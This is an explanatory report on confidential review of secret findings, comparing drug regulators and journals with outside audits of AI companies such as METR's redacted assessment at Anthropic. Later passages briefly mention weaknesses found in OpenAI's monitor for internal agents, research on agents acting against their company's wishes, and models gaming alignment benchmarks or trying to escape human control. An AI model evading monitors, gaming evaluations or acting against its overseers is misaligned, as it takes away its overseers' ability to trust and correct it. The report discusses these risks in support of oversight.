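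*Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in late November an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a page on CIRG's website for a statement the group had not yet published. That was enough to start speculation that somebody had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim. The lattice papers had nothing to do with RSA, so the reviewers don't seem to have leaked their contents. The rumours may have been a garbled version of the other findings, which the companies had kept from the public. On December 4, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him of a break in one widely used algorithm, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026). Schneier didn't know the details, and nobody has confirmed the break. Even without details,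 a correct rumour could help an attacker by showing which algorithm is worth attacking.

Fear of leaks is a good reason to limit who sees a poison's structure or an attack on encryption, but not to hide evidence that K-17 damages the heart, because a leak of that evidence would hurt the company and help patients. If one file contains both kinds of information, the company could publish the heart data and withhold the recipe. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for information about how AI companies use their own models, with summaries for the public and sensitive details for trusted third parties and regulators.

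CIRG has gone further and asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers could then distinguish a system that had survived a month of attacks by the best models from one that nobody had tested. But a public list of the systems that resisted would also suggest which ones had been broken, and attackers would start with any well-known system missing from it. Until users had replaced the broken systems, the companies could safely give the full list only to reviewers who agreed to keep it secret.

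## How well has confidential review worked for drugs and journals?

Confidential review has worked fairly well for deciding which drugs companies may sell, but much less well for informing doctors about their effects. Drug regulators see more evidence than journals do, and they often catch what published papers leave out. But for decades they kept most of their findings confidential, and misleading papers continued to influence treatment. Journals also review papers in confidence, but their reviewers are volunteers who may see little more than readers do.

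### How the FDA reviews secret data

Suppose the company behind K-17, the imaginary kidney drug, wants to sell it in the United States. It needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which takes these steps:

1. Before the first human trial, the company sends the FDA its animal data, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial from starting.
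2. After the human trials, usually several years later, the company applies for approval. It must submit full reports of its studies of K-17, including the ones that went badly, along with data on individual patients.
3. FDA doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists examine the application. The statisticians can rerun the company's analyses and try their own. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and laboratories and compare the records there with the submitted data.
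4. If the decision is difficult, the FDA may consult a committee of outside experts, usually in public.
5. After about a year, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it won't.

The inspections help show whether anybody made the measurements, which cryptography can't do. An inspector can ask a clinic for a particular patient's file. But the application covers only K-17, so the FDA would probably never hear about a poison among the fifty-nine compounds the company dropped.

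An FDA employee who reveals a trade secret can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. Before approving a drug, the agency traditionally wouldn't even confirm that an application existed unless the company had announced it. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) explains that companies in the United States and Europe submitted their trial data on the understanding that regulators would keep trade secrets confidential. Even after Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, the FDA maintained that the act did not cover data on safety and effectiveness.

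### Approvals, rejections and press releases

When the FDA approves a new drug, it posts its staff's reviews with trade secrets removed. These can run to hundreds of pages and include the reviewers' objections. The agency does not post the company's full trial reports or the patient data. Outsiders can request more documents, but Doshi and colleagues warn that this can take months or years.

The FDA kept its rejection letters secret for much longer. In 2015 FDA staff compared 61 of them with what the companies had told the public. Companies issued no press release for 11 of the rejections, and for another 13 they issued one that gave none of the FDA's reasons. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases did.

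In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters, all for drugs it had later approved. In September it added 89 for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future letters promptly. Wicks and Butler note in *Radical Transparency, Act II* (2025) that the public had never before been able to read such letters for unapproved drugs. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) warns companies that investors can now compare company statements with the FDA's own reasons for rejection.

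The FDA paused the new policy in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a petition asking for more say over what the agency released. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused April* (2026), the agency posted another 14 rejection letters in July, one of them on the day the drug's developer announced the rejection. The FDA has also proposed a rule that would stop it from treating the existence of an application as confidential.

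### Europe publishes the trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes drug companies' clinical study reports, which describe how a trial was planned and run and what it found. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, checked documents from 268 drug studies. The clinical study reports gave complete information on 90 per cent of the items that IQWiG needed to judge a trial, compared with 46 per cent for journal articles.

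EMA's *Clinical data publication* sets out the policy, under which the company first removes details that could identify patients. It can also propose to black out commercially confidential information, but it has to justify each redaction, and the EMA generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. A labelled black box marks each commercial redaction, so readers can see where something is missing. The agency aims to publish within 60 days of the final decision on a drug.

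Publication began in October 2016, but the EMA later suspended it for everything except COVID-19 medicines. The agency resumed publication in September 2023, starting with drugs containing new active substances. Since April 2025, according to Kirkegaard (2025), the policy has also covered new uses of existing drugs and applications that the agency rejected or the company withdrew.

The EMA does not publish data on individual patients and has traditionally not asked companies for them. Its assessors have mostly relied on the companies' analyses, though in 2022 the agency began a pilot to see whether it should examine the raw data itself. The FDA therefore sees more data than the EMA, although the EMA publishes more. If K-17's developer had left three patients out of its analysis without good reason, an FDA statistician would be more likely to notice than anyone reading the European reports.

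### Four years to get the Tamiflu reports

Before the flu pandemic of 2009, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug made by Roche. The US health department said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. Doshi and colleagues traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a 2003 paper that pooled ten of Roche's own trials.

Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar were reviewing the drug for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, and wanted the full trial reports. Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have kept everything secret, including the agreement itself, and the reviewers refused to sign. In December 2009, after they published their doubts in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Roche promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials within days.

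Roche provided about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be only part of the reports. Over the next year and a half, it gave several reasons for withholding the rest. It questioned the reviewers' independence, told them they already had all they needed, and said that assessing medicines in detail was the job of regulators. But the EMA told the reviewers that it didn't have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

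All 107 reports became public in April 2014, according to CEBM, Oxford University's centre for evidence-based medicine. That was more than four years after Roche's promise. The Cochrane team published its results at the same time in *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), which uses Tamiflu's generic name. In adults with flu, the drug shortened symptoms by about 17 hours but made no detectable difference to hospital admissions. It seemed to prevent pneumonia in one patient in a hundred, but nobody had confirmed those diagnoses with laboratory tests, and the benefit was not statistically significant in the five trials that recorded pneumonia more carefully. About one adult in 22 vomited because of the drug.

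The full trial data did not support the claim about hospital admissions, but they did not disprove it either, because few people in the trials became seriously ill. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites observational studies that consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients who took the drug. Those studies are weaker evidence than trials, because doctors choose who gets the drug, but they are the best evidence available for such patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention continued to recommend Tamiflu.

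The FDA had noticed the problem in 1999. It concluded that the same trials had not shown fewer complications, required Roche to state this on the label, and cited the company for claiming otherwise. But the EMA accepted that the drug reduced complications. The FDA did not publicly challenge its parent body, the health department, when officials there made much bolder claims.

### Study 329

Study 329 compared paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, with an older antidepressant and a placebo in 275 depressed teenagers. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, paid for the trial, which ran from 1994 to 1998. A 2001 paper in a leading child psychiatry journal called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective".

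*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial from the company's files. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the other drug tested, beat the placebo on any outcome specified in the trial's protocol. Patients on paroxetine also had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on the placebo.

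The team had to look beyond the published tables to find the harms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains that the researchers read the original forms for 34 per cent of the patients and reclassified some events. The company's records had listed some suicidal behaviour under vague headings such as mood lability. Someone with only the company's finished dataset could have rerun every calculation without discovering this.

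In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK for allegedly suppressing and misreporting trials of paroxetine in children, and the company agreed that year to post details of all its trials online. In 2013 GSK approved the team's analysis plan in just over five weeks, but the researchers could read the forms only through the company's remote system. The reanalysis appeared 14 years after the original paper. One team member, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK, so he wasn't neutral, but the team published its detailed tables and code for others to check.

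Here too, the regulator had known, because GSK had told the FDA that the trial had failed to show a benefit. The agency agreed and never approved paroxetine for depressed teenagers. Sasich (2015), in *Paroxetine and Study 329*, adds that the FDA's website had shown since 1998 that the drug was unproven in children. But paroxetine was already in pharmacies, American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, and many trusted the paper. The FDA's power to refuse approval therefore did little for teenagers.

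The paper is still in print. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting paroxetine for teenagers and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal added a warning notice only in 2025, after a lawyer sued for a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal had not yet finished its own investigation.

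Releasing the data doesn't guarantee that independent researchers will analyze them. A review cited by Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015) found just 37 published reanalyses of clinical trials, only five of them by researchers unconnected with the original work. But a third of the 37 led to a different interpretation, so more reanalysis would probably be worthwhile.

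### What regulators knew about antidepressants

Tamiflu and paroxetine were not unusual in this respect. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read every paper would have thought 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51 per cent positive.

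Companies had given the FDA the unflattering trials because approval required it. Journals cannot make companies submit failed trials. Turner could make the comparison only because the FDA had released its reviews.

Journals have improved since, but the problem remains. In November 2026 the psychiatrist Kevin Kennedy described spending more than 200 hours on FDA files, trial documents and legal filings about Auvelity, a newer antidepressant. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, he reports that a trial the agency had judged negative appeared in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* as clearly positive. The journal has published his letter about it.

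Outsiders sometimes notice a danger before regulators act on it. The FDA approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, in 1999. After its maker, GSK, agreed to post its trial results online, independent researchers pooled the unpublished results and found signs that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks. In 2010, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it. But the FDA began lifting most of its restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in risk. The outsiders may have overestimated the danger, though the public data gave regulators a good reason to look again.

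### AlphaFold 3 without its code

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. *Nature* received the paper, Abramson (2024), in December 2023 and published it on May 8, 2024. The companies withheld the code and the model's weights.

The reviewers didn't get the code either. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, asked for it repeatedly. GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers* reports that he told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake, and that *Nature* then published the revised paper without showing it to him. The companies had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer can't run. From this, Dunbrack could judge whether the method made sense, but not whether the accuracy figures were right.

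After publication, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website that allowed ten predictions a day. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature* that Dunbrack also signed, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the website did not accept new drug-like molecules. Outsiders therefore could not test one of the paper's central claims. The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a journal endorsing results that nobody could reproduce. More than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of May.

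Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, replied that the journal sometimes makes exceptions to its rules on code and considers factors such as biosecurity, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Biosecurity was a weak justification here, since John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. DeepMind had also spoken of protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a reprint of a *Nature* news story.

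Within days of the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and they did so on November 11. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, on request. Researchers at the University of Basel and elsewhere soon tested the model on about 2,600 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, which Dunbrack could not have done during peer review. The model's accuracy fell sharply on structures unlike its training data. Isomorphic later used the same benchmark, Runs N' Poses, to advertise IsoDDE.

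*Nature*'s best defence was that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a journal, so editors should make it easier for companies to submit their work. Isomorphic's next system, IsoDDE, partly supports this argument, because the company described it in a report on its own website and withheld the method entirely. But readers of that report at least knew that no journal had vouched for it. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University also worried that exceptions for companies would lower the standard for everyone.

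### What journals require

Journals' written rules are stricter than the AlphaFold 3 episode suggests. *Nature* asks authors to declare restrictions at submission and to give editors and reviewers, on request, any new code central to a paper's claims. *Science* expects authors to share the data and code readers need to assess a paper. Both allow exceptions, so a proprietary dataset or model does not automatically rule a paper out.

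Since 2018, medical journals that follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required researchers reporting clinical trials to state whether they will share their data, but researchers can comply by stating that they won't. Naudet argues in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing* that even a promise to share doesn't ensure that anyone gets the data, and that journals should enforce a stronger rule.

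An editor could do more to check a paper without publishing any secrets. For AlphaFold 3, the companies could have given reviewers temporary access to the model on a private server, so they could test it on molecules of their choice. The reviewers would still have been volunteers with only a few weeks, but they could at least have checked some of the paper's numbers.

### When confidential review works

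Confidential review worked best when reviewers could refuse something the company wanted, see the raw data, and call on expert staff with enough time. Even then, the public benefited fully only if someone later published the reviewers' findings. The table compares the FDA's review of a new drug with the review of AlphaFold 3 and an AI-generated result that needs no approval.

| Condition | New drug at the FDA | AlphaFold 3 at *Nature* | AI-generated result that needs no approval |
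|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Yes, over sales in the United States | Editors could reject the paper; reviewers could only advise | None |
| Access to raw data | Yes, including individual patients | Reviewers got pseudocode, not code | Whatever the company offers |
| Expert staff | Full-time specialists and inspectors | Expert volunteers | Whoever the company invites |
| Later publication | Staff reviews after approval; rejection letters less reliably | Paper at once, code after six months | The company decides |

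The power to refuse approval or publication matters most because it gets reviewers the data. Roche and GSK spent years arguing with academics over the kind of documents companies routinely send to the FDA. But reviewers also have to use that power, and the EMA had never asked for the missing Tamiflu reports. Public protest got the AlphaFold 3 code released even though the protesters had no formal power, but scientists can't protest the withholding of a result they have never heard of.

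Many AI-generated results will never need approval. A company can announce a theorem, a battery material or an analysis of public health records whenever it likes, or keep it secret and use it. Even for K-17, the company needs no permission while it is only testing the drug in mice and describing the results to investors. In these cases, an outside reviewer would depend on the company's goodwill, as auditors at AI companies often do, unless a legislature required disclosure, which it could do only within constitutional limits.

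In *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, Price and Rai (2021) argue that results from machine learning need especially close scrutiny because the most interesting ones tend to be counterintuitive, and it takes careful checking to distinguish a real discovery from a misleading correlation. They propose using regulators and customers, among others, to make developers disclose more. A customer can have real power because it can refuse to buy. A large drug company considering buying the rights to K-17 would demand the raw data and probably repeat the mouse experiment first. If the experiment failed, though, the company would have little reason to tell anyone, and it would probably have signed a confidentiality agreement.

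## Can auditors inside AI companies stand in for public scrutiny?

Auditors inside AI companies can partly stand in for public scrutiny. They can read records that no outsider sees, and can notice when the company tells the public less than it knows. But if the company removes the evidence from their report, readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

The fullest case so far is an assessment of Anthropic by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and how dangerous that was. It didn't check whether any particular discovery was correct, so the case bears on AI-generated results only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because the most informative records were also the ones competitors would most like to read,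 as they would be for anyone investigating K-17, the imaginary kidney drug.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute. METR's own list of what it had access to, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR called the access unprecedented.

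Anthropic invited METR in but did not pay it. The nonprofit is funded by donations and takes no money for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR used most of Anthropic's free allowance to analyse data, so presumably some of the analysis of Anthropic ran on Anthropic's own models, which is convenient but not ideal.

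### Twice as fast, give or take

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It described the uncertainty as high and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is a measure called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

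METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, but substantially uncertain about the 80 per cent.

Outsiders could not have worked this out from released models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models can argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models rule out that reading, so access to them changed the answer as well as adding detail.

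### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, which they did. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

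The report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists things METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (roughly, how much better the training methods are getting), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. AECI remained in the report.

The redactions weaken some conclusions much more than others. Readers can at least argue about the AECI estimate, because METR published the interval and the alternatives. But METR also reported seeing no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A reader who suspects that a shortage of chips or good training data will soon slow Anthropic down can't examine the analysis behind METR's conclusion.

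According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. So readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty, and another competent team might have read the same data differently. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

The table is still better than silence, because readers know what kinds of evidence are missing and that the conclusions depend on them. European drug reports also mark what a company has blacked out, but the company has to justify each redaction to a regulator, whereas Anthropic could decide on its own what to redact.

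### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's most useful finding may have been a difference between the Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026 and a private version that METR was able to read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

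The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. "Less than two" and "about two" both accurately describe 1.97, but readers can see only from the second that the company is at the threshold. METR suggested that "about two" would have been more informative.

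METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the threshold, finding it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

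Anthropic had by then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, the company said in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't show that METR changed anybody's mind, since Anthropic had already said in the earlier filing that this might happen. But without the evaluators, the public would not have known that Anthropic had been less certain in August than it sounded.

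METR had also criticised Anthropic publicly before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier work had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

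### Parliament asks for the rest

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions.

On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either the unredacted METR report or the omitted material. In a one-page letter, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added, calling this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

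Anthropic has all the data, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a drug company's agreement with an outside finding that its product was dangerous. The drug company would be speaking against its own interest. Anthropic's interest is less clear, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

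Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for the unredacted report in confidence by December 11. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something is not necessarily a good reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. The deadline had not passed as of December 5.

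Byrne seems right on the narrow point. White's reason was that rivals would benefit, but they don't benefit from a document that a committee reads in a locked room. Anthropic could argue that committees leak, or that agreeing to this request would soon bring the same one from a dozen other parliaments, but White made neither argument in the letter.

It is less clear how much the committee could do with the report. If METR's specialists found the evidence ambiguous after eleven weeks, MPs would need expert help to interpret it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic on model safety, might be able to read the material and tell the committee whether it supports METR's conclusions. That would give the public a second opinion, which the redactions now prevent, without revealing anything to rivals.

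### Who decides what evaluators may publish?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters in October that both companies were privately seeking significant control over publication.

Those people said the companies were worried that evaluators might take proprietary information to a rival. One of them described two safeguards under discussion: having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

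Having a manager sit in on interviews and limiting each evaluator to one company would probably reduce leaks, but both would make the evaluations worse. Researchers are less likely to tell an evaluator about a problem when a manager is in the room, and an evaluator who can work at only one company can't easily tell whether its practices are unusually bad. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk that AI agents inside a company might act against its wishes. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions.

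On October 15, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"), reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

A ban on vetoes protects less than it seems to, because a company can still remove evidence. METR published its assessment three weeks later with its main conclusions intact, but Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Amodei had promised no editorial control over "key findings", and Anthropic kept that promise in a literal sense.

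Formal rights are a poor guide to how much readers get to see. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of a different part of the August Risk Report, under older terms that did allow Anthropic to veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, in what they called a relatively lightweight review, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company will want to remove, so better access could make reports more reliable but harder for readers to check.

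### What METR depends on

METR takes no money from the companies it evaluates, but it needs their permission to do this work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted in its assessment that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This gives METR a reason to choose its complaints carefully, though it doesn't mean that METR softened anything. Readers can't see which complaints it decided not to make.

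METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. One person is a large share of a team of two and a half full-time people, although disclosure and a second reader are the sensible remedies. The problem is likely to recur, because AI companies want to hire the people best qualified to judge their research.

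Anthropic also narrowed the investigation while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as a lack of time. But a company that can cancel a check can avoid an embarrassing finding, and an evaluator working at the company's invitation can only report the cancellation.

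Evaluators also depend on employees, because databases leave out much of what matters in a company. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, and one of them said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety, but staff elsewhere may well be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

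### Three ways to let auditors in

The most systematic proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels range from an audit of limited length to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for leading developers in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

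A scale like this would discourage a company from presenting a brief visit as a thorough investigation. METR's eleven weeks would rank near the lower end, because the team worked largely from data Anthropic chose to show it and had no power to search for more.

Brief audits also leave nobody to check what happens next. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

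Embedding evaluators inside companies is meant to solve that problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models develop during training, follow decisions as people make them and talk directly to staff. Such evaluators could notice that a fix was never made. But Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

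Financial conflicts of interest could become a problem as AI companies embed more evaluators. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But even if Accenture owns no shares, it has more to lose from a damning report than a nonprofit funded by donations, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

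With secure access, an auditor can query a dataset or send test cases to an AI model on a protected server without taking either away. The team that reanalysed Study 329, the paroxetine trial, read patients' forms this way through GSK's remote system. Secure access works well if the auditor already knows what to ask. It is much less useful for discovering a problem nobody has thought of, because the auditor sees only the data the company has put on the server.

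| Design | What the auditor sees | What it would probably miss | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short audit | Records the company supplies | Anything the company leaves out, and whether it later fixes the problems | Whatever survives redaction |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of what an employee sees, for months | Problems staff are afraid to mention, and records too numerous to read | Whatever survives redaction |
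| Secure access | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Problems the auditor didn't think to ask about | The tests and scores, if the contract allows |
| Continuous, deception-resistant verification | Evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty | Little, in theory | Depends on the terms |

The designs are compatible, and a good audit of a research company would probably combine embedded auditors with secure tests. Under any of these designs, what the public gets to read depends on who controls redaction, and companies currently negotiate that control with each evaluator.

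Many more of these negotiations are about to take place. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that six of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might check them against, aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

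### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argued in September that the discussion was moving too quickly from evidence to verification (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, 2026). The argument starts from the premise that the science is immature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment benchmarks may only have learned to do well on benchmarks. What companies say about these risks is mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, thinking of ways the company might be wrong and looking for evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can.

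Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying. They would not have to trust them to make the right call on a difficult scientific question, because they could look at the evidence and form their own view. Cotra expects three benefits:

- AI companies would learn from one another. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from what is public.
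- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they have much less to gain from going faster.
- The public could tell good evaluators from bad ones. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one and nobody will notice.

The third benefit is the most relevant to secret scientific results. Suppose the K-17 company hires an evaluator who spends a week in the office and writes that the mouse data "appear sound". Unless the evaluator says what they examined, readers can't tell whether the investigation was thorough.

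AI companies reply that publication would help malicious actors and competitors. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could be misused, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would rather give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on its behalf.

The misuse argument is strong for some kinds of evidence, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards, but when Anthropic refused the UK committee, it cited concerns about rivals instead. Cotra counts it as a benefit if rivals learn from published evidence. The two positions are compatible when the evidence concerns a safety technique, because a better way of monitoring agents doesn't make anyone's next model more powerful. They conflict over evidence of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving,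 which outsiders need to judge the danger but which may also help a competitor see which methods are worth copying. A person who has dealt with the AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic can also present its redactions as a safety measure. Amodei has called on the industry to slow down, and a report that helped every other developer catch up would accelerate it. Byrne took the refusal to publish the redacted material as a sign that the company cared more about competition than safety. The redacted passages might show which interpretation is right, but the public can't read them.

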